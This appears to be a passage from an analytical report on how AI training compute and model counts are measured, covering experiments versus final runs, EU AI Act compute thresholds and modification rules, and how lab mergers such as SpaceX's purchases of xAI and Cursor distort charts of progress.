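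These are shares of spending. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. If utilisation in experiments were half that in final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations.

If V3's final run made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of its development cost, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the three companies' ratios cover all their models over a year, and DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments.

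Smaller projects can report all the computation they used. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a language model design, lists about 3,700 chip-hours for the experiments it presents and another 7,000 for experiments it left out. The published experiments therefore used about 35% of the total.

It is also sometimes unclear whether a training run is an experiment or part of the final run. Olmo's developers trained several versions at different learning rates, which control how strongly each step changes the weights, before choosing how to continue. The released model was not built from the unsuccessful versions, but the developers needed them to find the successful one. *Olmo 3* therefore reports elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure, and notes that pretraining hours omit these trial runs and the repeated testing between stages.

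### Hardware, money and efficiency

Counting only the new computation is usually the right way to estimate what hardware a project needs, provided that the base model is available. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists two models with 70 billion weights each. The developers of Apertus started from scratch and used about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips. The developers of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, adapted Meta's Llama with about 76,000 chip-hours on at most 192 chips. A government that can download Llama needs about an eightieth of the chip-hours, but the Apertus figure is the better estimate for one that wants to be independent of Meta.

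A company's total compute use should count each base model once and include failed runs and experiments. In the example of models A and B, the total is 10 units plus whatever compute the developer used for experiments. Adding up the training compute of all the company's models can overstate the total by counting shared bases more than once and understate it by omitting experiments, and there is no reason for these errors to cancel out.

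Efficiency is measured by the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, so the count should include the base, and any teacher if the question is what it would take to start from nothing. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 59.1% for V3. The new work on R1 took about a nineteenth of V3's chip-hours and cost $294,000, but training R1 from scratch would have cost far more because it would have included training the base. With the base counted, R1 needed about 5% more chip-hours than V3. A gain of 12 points for 5% more computation is still impressive, and it supports Epoch AI's view that post-training had become unusually productive.

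The computation used for experiments belongs in an estimate of the resources needed to discover a method, but not in a measure of the method's efficiency, because a developer can repeat the final run without repeating the search. A competitor that learns the method from a publication, or trains on another company's outputs, can avoid much of that search.

For GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the answer changes with the definition.

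| What counts | GPT-5 compared with GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Final run, including any reused base | Very likely less |
| Final run, without any reused base | Very likely less |
| Post-training only | Probably more |
| Final run and teacher models | Unknown, but more if GPT-4.5 was a teacher |
| All computation during development | Probably more |

The second row follows from the first because leaving out a reused base could only lower GPT-5's figure, and OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4.5 as a new, larger model. For the last row, Epoch AI relies on projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These totals cover the whole company by calendar year. Some of the experiments served o3 or models that OpenAI never released, and others may have helped several models at once, so assigning a share to GPT-5 requires another rule.

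A fall in training compute from one release to the next therefore does not show that the developer cut its research effort or that progress slowed. The measured growth in frontier compute also depends on whether the series follows the largest models or the best ones. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest models grew fivefold a year, which would be more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Over the same period, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not always better than smaller rivals.

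## Counting models above a compute threshold: Epoch's database and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. How many models the rule covers depends on estimates of their compute and on what counts as one model.

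In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. It believed another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. It classed its evidence as high-precision for nine of the 33 and as speculative for ten. Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case. Its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered $10^{25}$ FLOP, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported $10^{25}$ FLOP.

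Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the models, and only two were above $10^{26}$: Grok-3 at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ and Claude Opus 4 at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. GPT-4.5 would also be above $10^{26}$ according to the estimate based on chips and training time, but Epoch AI used the estimate based on benchmark scores.

The list treats all fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as one model. But it counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately, even though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If all three share the same base, counting separate pretraining runs would give 31. Counting every set of weights would give a far larger number. The model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos,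 2025). Most of these were presumably based on smaller Llama models.

### The citation rule in Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database page requires more than 1,000 citations for a model to count as notable on that basis, while its June 2026 documentation requires more than 5,000. The lower figure was in use in May 2025, when Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* referred to it. Both pages describe a database of about 3,500 models, so Epoch AI probably raised the requirement in one place and left the old figure in the other. The changelog, whose last entry is from July 2025, doesn't record a change.

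A stricter citation rule mainly removes small academic models, because expensive ones still qualify by cost. The cost threshold rises over time because it is \$1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model had cost \$400 million, others would need to have cost more than \$4 million to qualify this way.

Any citation rule can distort a trend in the average compute of notable models. A small model from 2015 has had years longer to collect citations than an equally influential one from last year. The data therefore include too few small models from recent years, which raises the average for those years and makes growth look too fast. Epoch AI found signs of this citation delay in its own data. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, but in a copy of the database from a year earlier, the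 decline began earlier. Requiring 5,000 citations instead of 1,000 lengthens the delay but also removes some of the old small models, so it could make measured growth either faster or slower.

Epoch AI selects its list of frontier models only by compute, so citations don't affect it. The important choice is how many models to include at each date.

### Chinese models and the rest

Epoch AI's comparison of compute growth in China and elsewhere shows the effect of that choice. The comparison started with a copy of Epoch AI's database from 7 January 2025, which contained 2,361 models. Of these, 2,233 had both a date and a compute figure, and 485 of those 2,233 came from an organisation headquartered in China.

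Epoch AI then removed separately fine-tuned versions of other models, such as Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM. Otherwise one large training run could fill the list. Suppose the largest base model used 100 units of compute and nine other teams each fine-tuned it with one more unit. If the compute figure for each fine-tuned model included the base model's 100 units, all ten models could be in the top 10 and displace nine independent training runs.

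Next, Epoch AI kept each model that was among the ten largest in its group when it came out. It then removed models that were not language or multimodal models, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. The order of these steps matters because early language models used much less compute than the largest models of other kinds. If Epoch AI had selected language models first and then taken the top 10, it would have kept more of the small ones from before 2020, and the trend would have started lower and probably risen faster.

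The table gives the annual growth in compute under three choices. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how fast the gap between the groups widened.

| Choice | China | Elsewhere | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10, as published | 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 66% |
| Largest model only | 3.1 times | 4.2 times | 35% |
| Top 10, lines chosen by a single statistical criterion | 3.5 times | 4.3 times | 23% |

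Epoch AI says the trends are not highly sensitive to whether it uses the top 10 models or only the largest. That is reasonable for each growth rate alone, but the gap widens about half as fast in the second row as in the first. The gap widens in all three rows, so the widening is more certain than its speed. The choice of trend line also affects how far behind China appears. Chinese models would need two years at the published growth rate to reach the level of the others' trend at that time, or a year and a half at 3.5 times a year.

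### Projections that count only new training runs

In a May 2025 report, Epoch AI projected that if past trends continued, about 10 notable models would exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The projection for 2030 is 61 in a conservative scenario, where the most expensive computing cluster costs \$30 billion, and 528 in an aggressive scenario, where it costs \$1 trillion.

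These figures include only models with a new training run of their own. GPT-4o counts as one model, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base, together count as one. Epoch AI chose this rule because post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track, and it warns that a law might count each of them. If every training run led to three variants and a law counted them all, the 235 models would become 705, more than in the aggressive scenario.

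Counting only notable models also lowers the total, especially at thresholds far below the largest training runs. When Epoch AI wrote the report, at least 324 models were probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch AI expects $10^{26}$ FLOP to be average for a notable model by 2030, so its 2030 count could miss many models for the same reason.

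Epoch AI tested its method on older data. Averaged over four thresholds, its projections of the number of new models in a year were off by about 5 models after two years and 8.5 models after five.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, also relies mainly on Epoch AI's data on notable models. It gives a range of 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028.

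### When a model stays the same under EU law

The AI Act doesn't define where one model ends and the next begins, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, a model's *lifecycle* begins with its large pretraining run. Any changes the provider makes after that, before or after release, are part of the same model. This is the rule of same descent, applied only to changes made by one company. OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 would count as one model if both came from the same pretraining run, and so would a base model and the reasoning model that its developer made from it. A new pretraining run starts a new model even if the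 product keeps its name.

The rule suits the law's purpose because the provider's duties continue through every update. The provider must keep the documentation current and assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and it can't escape these duties by renaming the next version. But counting models under this rule would measure progress poorly, since a large gain from reinforcement learning would not add to the count.

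The Commission settled on this rule only in the final text. In May 2025, Epoch AI read the draft guidelines as counting a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions, notes that this test now applies only when a company other than the original developer modifies a model. A developer that uses half as much compute for post-training as for pretraining therefore still has one model, but would have had two under Epoch AI's reading of the draft.

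The Commission's guidelines don't specify whether a small model distilled from a larger one belongs to the larger model's lifecycle if the small model had its own pretraining run. The Commission names distillation, along with rounding the weights and merging, among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, and gives this as a reason for defining "model" broadly.

### Which compute the EU adds up

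To compare a model with the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the provider adds up all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of training data that is not publicly accessible. If the provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A provider that merges several models adds up the compute that went into each.

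The provider can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, publicly accessible training data, and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission also lets it leave out the training of a teacher model, but generating the teacher's data usually counts. Epoch AI left both of these questions open.

The small model with the large teacher in the earlier example has a total of $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP under the guidelines, well below the threshold. Counting the teacher's own training would raise the total to more than three times the threshold.

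Merging models can instead cause compute to be overcounted. Suppose a company trains a base model with $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, uses another $0.5 \times 10^{24}$ to make each of two versions, and merges them. It has used $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP altogether, but adding the full totals of both versions counts the base twice and gives $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. The guidelines contain no explicit instruction to count the shared base only once.

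Providers have to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Their estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith could have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. They also have to keep counting after release. A model that took $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at first would cross the threshold if its developer later added $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

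A second threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. It applies to models that generate text, speech, images or video, and counts only compute that directly changes the weights. A model can exceed this threshold without being general-purpose, such as one trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

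A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the condition

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

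Suppose company A trains a model with $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and publishes the weights and this figure. A third of that compute is $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Who trains the model further | Additional FLOP | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | None | Same model, with a new total of $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Company B | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ | B becomes a provider |
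| Company C | $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ | C does not become a provider |
| Company C, if A's figure is secret and C can't estimate it | $0.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $0.33 \times 10^{25}$ | C becomes a provider |

Companies A and B do the same amount of work on the same weights, but only B becomes a new provider. B has to document only its modification. However, because A's model already posed systemic risk, the law presumes that B's modified model does too, so B has to notify the Commission. Company C's duties depend on whether A publishes how much compute it used, which most leading developers don't do.

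The rule can also leave a model above the threshold with no provider bound by the systemic-risk duties. Suppose one company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and another modifies it using $2 \times 10^{24}$ more, for a total of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The first company never crossed the threshold, and the second added only 22% of the original compute, which is less than one-third. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if the model had changed significantly, but no one could identify the case from the compute figures alone.

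The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had instead set a fixed limit of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, along with minimum costs, for fine-tuning a model that already exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP. That limit equals 30% of the training compute of a model just above the threshold, but 6% for a model that took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

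### Techniques that need less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, examined four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold.

Under Senate Bill 1047, fine-tuning would apparently have counted only if the original model was already above $10^{26}$ FLOP. A developer could then have trained a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, fine-tuned it with another $5 \times 10^{25}$, and stayed outside the bill's scope despite using $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ in total. Executive Order 14110, the US reporting rule that President Trump revoked in 2025, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, which closes this gap when developers fine-tune their own models.

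Counting all fine-tuning would cover a huge number of trivial changes, so Pistillo and Villalobos proposed to count it only above 15% of the original compute. They started from the error a model makes in predicting text, which varies by about 1% by chance. To be confident of a real improvement, they wanted a fall of 2%. In the scaling law they used, error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, and

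$$1.144^{-0.15} \approx 0.98$$

so a 2% fall requires 14.4% more compute. By the same formula, the Commission's limit of a third corresponds to a fall of about 4%.

Both limits are based on the assumption that further training improves a model about as much per unit of compute as pretraining does, but DeepSeek's R1 improved greatly on V3 with only about 5% more chip-hours. If another company had made R1 from V3, the modification would have been far below either limit. A relative compute limit therefore excludes trivial fine-tuning well but tends to miss the changes that matter most.

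Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar forms of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given performance up to tenfold, but the evidence varies widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, while another model needed only a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. A developer could also keep in-house a teacher model that exceeds the threshold and sell only the student.

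They suggest either applying the law to the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to $10^{24}$ FLOP in the EU. The first option is more precise because it distinguishes students of strong teachers from students of weak ones, but it requires the regulator to know which model was the teacher. The Commission adopted neither. Its guidelines may still cover a hidden teacher, since they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service. It is debatable whether generating training data is such a process.

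*Model expansion* adds untrained weights to a trained model and trains the larger result, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. The EU now counts the smaller model's training toward total compute, so a developer can't split one large run into two parts that are each below the threshold. Expansion still saves compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos would offset this with a lower threshold of $2$ to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for expanded models. But every improvement in training efficiency also saves compute, and a separate threshold for each technique would soon be unmanageable. It seems more practical to revise the general threshold regularly.

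A developer can also let a model compute much longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about 100 times as much training compute, up to a limit. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total, so a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP could count as one trained with $10^{26}$. The legal status of a set of weights would then depend on a setting that customers can often change. They concede that this rule would be hard to enforce, and that the added cost of every answer makes longer computation less attractive to developers.

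The EU has a more general way to handle all these techniques, because its threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The number of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP therefore only approximates the number the law covers. Designation fits the aim of the law better than a compute figure, but someone first has to notice and test the model.

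### The threshold in 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

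An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to cross the existing threshold within months.

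A higher threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also let more models stay below it through distillation and other ways of saving compute. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the law's presumption would have applied to only two of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

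## Google DeepMind, xAI and Cursor: when a lab merges or is bought

The EU's rule for modified models depends on which company does the further training. Anyone who charts progress by lab also has to decide what counts as one company, and a merger makes that unclear. A lab can lose its name but keep its researchers, or a new owner can keep the name and use the lab's computers for something else.

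### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Until April 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two large AI research groups: DeepMind, founded in 2010 and based in the UK, and the Brain team at Google Research in the United States. The two merged on 20 April into one unit led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, as Google DeepMind (2023) announced that day.

Epoch AI uses one standard name for each organisation in its database, so "University of California, Berkeley" becomes "UC Berkeley". But it treats Google Brain, Google and Google DeepMind as different organisations despite their similar names. This preserves the record of who made each model at the time. Anyone measuring how Google's output has changed has to decide which of these names to combine.

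Suppose lab A published six notable models in the year before a merger, lab B published five, and the merged lab published eight in the year after. Output rose by 60% if the chart treats the merged lab as a continuation of B, but fell by 27% if it adds A and B together. Epoch AI's database can also list several organisations for one model, so a model that A and B made together would appear in both their counts. If there were two such models, the labs published only nine different models before the merger, and output fell by 11%.

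The same choice affects growth in compute. Suppose the two predecessors had 2 and 3 units, and the merged lab has 10 a year later. Measured from the larger predecessor, compute grew by a factor of 3.3. Measured from their sum, it grew by a factor of 2. The two results are consistent, because

$$\frac{10}{3} = \frac{5}{3} \times \frac{10}{5}$$

The factor of 5/3 comes from putting existing computers under one management, and the factor of 2 comes from new computers. An estimate of how fast the world's AI compute is growing should use only the factor of 2.

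Totals such as chips, spending and revenue can be added across labs, but records such as the largest training run or the best score can't. If the figures are the compute of each lab's largest training run, the starting point is 3 units rather than the sum of 5, because neither predecessor had trained a model with 5 units. The largest run grew from 3 units to 10, perhaps partly because the merger let researchers pool their chips.

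A merger can also lengthen a lab's lead. Suppose lab A reaches a benchmark score in January, lab B in March and lab C in July. While A and B are separate, A is two months ahead of the next lab. If A and B merge and the chart combines their histories, the lead becomes six months because B no longer counts as a competitor, even though no model has improved and C is as far behind A as before.

### Restating the past as if the merger had already happened

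After some mergers, accountants keep a company's figures comparable over time by recalculating earlier years as if the companies had already been one. The rocket company SpaceX did this after it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, includes the results of xAI and the social network X for every period it covers. SpaceX says this is because the companies were already under common control.

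The filing breaks down the 2025 results by business, so readers can estimate how much the restatement changed them. SpaceX did not own xAI at any point that year.

| 2025, in billions of dollars | Rockets and satellites only | Restated, with xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | 3.8 profit | 2.6 loss |
| Capital expenditure | 8.0 | 20.7 |

Without the restatement, the acquisition would look like growth. In the first quarter of 2026 the combined company had revenue of $4.7 billion, or $18.8 billion at an annual rate. That is 21% above the 2025 figure for rockets and satellites alone, but less than 1% above the restated figure. (A single quarter is a rough guide to a year, but the error from comparing different companies is much larger here than any growth.)

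Restated figures also can't be joined to older ones. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* warns that the new revenue figures for 2023 and 2024, $10.4 billion and $14.0 billion, differ from those SpaceX disclosed before.

The chart in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) shows growth of about a third a year. This rate is sound because all three yearly figures include xAI and X. Comparing an older 2023 figure that excludes them with the new 2025 figure would give a higher rate.

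Restating works for revenue, which can be added up regardless of who earned it, but it is less reliable for research because labs may duplicate each other's work. If labs A and B had each used 1 of their units on the same experiments, a single lab could have got the same results with 4 units instead of 5, and useful compute would have grown by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2. The Next Web reported an internal rivalry between Brain and DeepMind, which makes some duplication likely but doesn't show how much there was.

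A lab can also lose staff when it is bought. In June 2026 a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing did not mention the exodus of xAI co-founders after the acquisition, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that xAI lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff. These departures don't change past revenue, but they make xAI's earlier models a weaker guide to what the merged company will build next, and some of the people who built those models may now be improving a competitor's.

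### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI began in 2023 and released its first model, Grok-1, that November. It acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026. The name Grok continued throughout, so a chart of models by product name has no break. A chart by owner has two.

SpaceX now reports Grok, X and its AI data centres together as its "AI segment", which had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. It has restated the segment's revenue back to 2023, when Grok was on the market for only about two months, so nearly all of that year's revenue must have come from X. A chart of the segment's revenue over time would therefore show almost entirely social network revenue at first, with AI revenue gradually added.

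The user figures have the same problem, although SpaceX gives enough detail to correct for it. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, but only 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. The combined figure had risen by 6% since December, while the number using the AI features had risen by 31%. Counting all Grok and X users therefore makes the AI business look much larger and its growth much slower.

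SpaceX also claims that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond within two years of its first release, sooner than other leading developers did. This comparison requires a starting date for each rival. For Google DeepMind, that could be the release of its first model after the 2023 merger or of a much older model from one of its predecessors. The later date would make Google look fast too, even though its researchers had already been building models for years.

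### Compute that a lab owns, rents or uses

A lab's reported compute can mean the chips it owns, the chips it rents from others, or the chips that train and run its own models. The three were easier to confuse when most labs' chips ran only their own models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI continued to use a separate data centre, Colossus 2.

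In its 1 June filing, SpaceX put the combined capacity of the two data centres at about 1,000 megawatts. The table breaks down that capacity, assuming that this total and the figure for Colossus 1 measure power in the same way.

| What counts as a company's compute | SpaceX, megawatts | Anthropic, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | About 1,000 | 0 |
| Rented from the other company | 0 | More than 300 |
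| Available for its own models | Less than 700 | More than 300 |

Only the last row divides the capacity without counting any of it twice. A ranking that counted owned chips for SpaceX and rented chips for Anthropic would add up to 1,300 megawatts, when only 1,000 exist. The amount of compute SpaceX owned did not change in May, but the amount left for its own models fell by about 30%.

This affects estimates of training compute that start from a lab's chip count. An analyst who assumed that all 1,000 megawatts were available to train Grok, when only 700 were, would overestimate its training compute by 43%. SpaceX's capital expenditure is an even less direct guide. Its AI segment spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025, but data centres built with that money can serve Claude as well as Grok. Rent from Anthropic probably also counts as AI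 revenue for SpaceX, so a rise in that revenue could reflect demand for a competitor's model.

The extra capacity also doesn't translate directly into larger Claude models. According to xAI, Anthropic planned to use it to serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. Anthropic needed it because demand had grown far faster than planned. The deal may still have helped with training by freeing other chips, but adding 300 megawatts to an estimate of Anthropic's training compute would be a mistake.

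### Cursor's models and the Chinese model beneath them

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, is a harder case because its best-known models started from another company's weights. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained an option to either buy Anysphere for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The companies reached a binding agreement in June, and the purchase closed on 14 August. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that Cursor kept its name.

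Cursor had already released a coding model called Composer 2 in March, without mentioning at launch that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) later described how Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate base models on coding knowledge and on Cursor's own code. Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

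Cursor trained Composer 2 in two stages. It continued pretraining on a large amount of data, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in the same harness its customers use. The report gives scores for both the base model and Cursor's models, all in Cursor's harness. SWE-bench Multilingual tests software repairs in several programming languages, Terminal-Bench tests work on a command line, and CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers.

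| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Before any training by Cursor, Kimi K2.5 scored within a point of Composer 1.5 on the two public tests. Any company that downloaded Kimi could have started from that level. Cursor's training then added 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 25.3 on CursorBench.

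Some of that gain comes from the fit between model and harness. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own set-up, less than a point below Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure of 50.8 is about 11 points below Composer 2's, so Cursor's training did more than adapt Kimi to a new harness. The CursorBench result is the hardest to interpret because Cursor designed the test to resemble its customers' work and trained the model for the same kind of work. A large gain there is good for those customers but is weaker evidence of better programming ability in general.

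We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 came from Moonshot's base model. Finding out would require applying the same training to Composer 1.5's base. Cursor did try its continued pretraining on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, but it did so to test whether better code prediction led to better results from reinforcement learning, not to compare base models.

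The improvement from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 is easier to attribute because both models start from Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Composer 2 had scored 73.7%. Moonshot's pretraining can't explain that difference, so it came from Cursor's training or its harness. The CursorBench score rose only from 61.3% to 63.2%, but Cursor had moved to a new version of the test in between.

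Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, defended the company's claim to Composer 2 by saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%. If Kimi K2.5 took 1 unit of compute, these shares imply that Cursor's training took about 3 units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5. Both are far above the third of a unit at which the European Commission's guidelines would normally make Cursor the provider of a modified model.

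Robinson's figure fairly answers the suspicion that Cursor had merely renamed Kimi. But a share of compute is not the same as a share of ability, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Without a base, Cursor would have had to use its 3 units of compute to teach the model basic language and knowledge as well as programming. According to The Decoder, Cursor is now training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the compute. A chart that joins Composer 2.5 to that successor will count the change of base as part of Cursor's progress.

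### Who gets the credit after the purchase

SpaceX restated its accounts on the grounds of common control, but that reason does not apply to Cursor, which Musk did not control before the purchase. A buyer normally includes such a company's results only from the day the deal closes. A chart of AI labs that followed this practice would add all of Cursor's coding models to SpaceX's on 14 August 2026, while a chart that restated the past would credit SpaceX with Composer 2 in March. Neither chart would show how fast xAI's own researchers were improving Grok.

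From now on, the two are also hard to separate. Cursor presents Grok 4.6, which came out two days before the deal closed, as an early example of what it and SpaceX can build together. The companies were still under separate ownership when the model was released, so a database that allows several organisations per model can list both as its makers. Anyone drawing a chart with one line per lab has to assign the model to one of them.

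Use of Cursor's product is a poor measure of either company's models, because customers could also choose models from other developers. OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. If Cursor's customers switched to Composer or Grok as a result, those models' share of use would rise even if the models had not improved.

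Nationality raises the same issue as ownership. Epoch AI assigns a model to the country of the organisation that developed it and records the base model separately, so Composer 2 would count as American if Cursor were its only listed developer. Whether nationality follows the developer or the base model could decide Sentinel's forecasting question about whether a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 160 by March 2027. If an American company trained an open Chinese model further and reached 160 before any Chinese company did, the answer would be yes only if the base model determined nationality.
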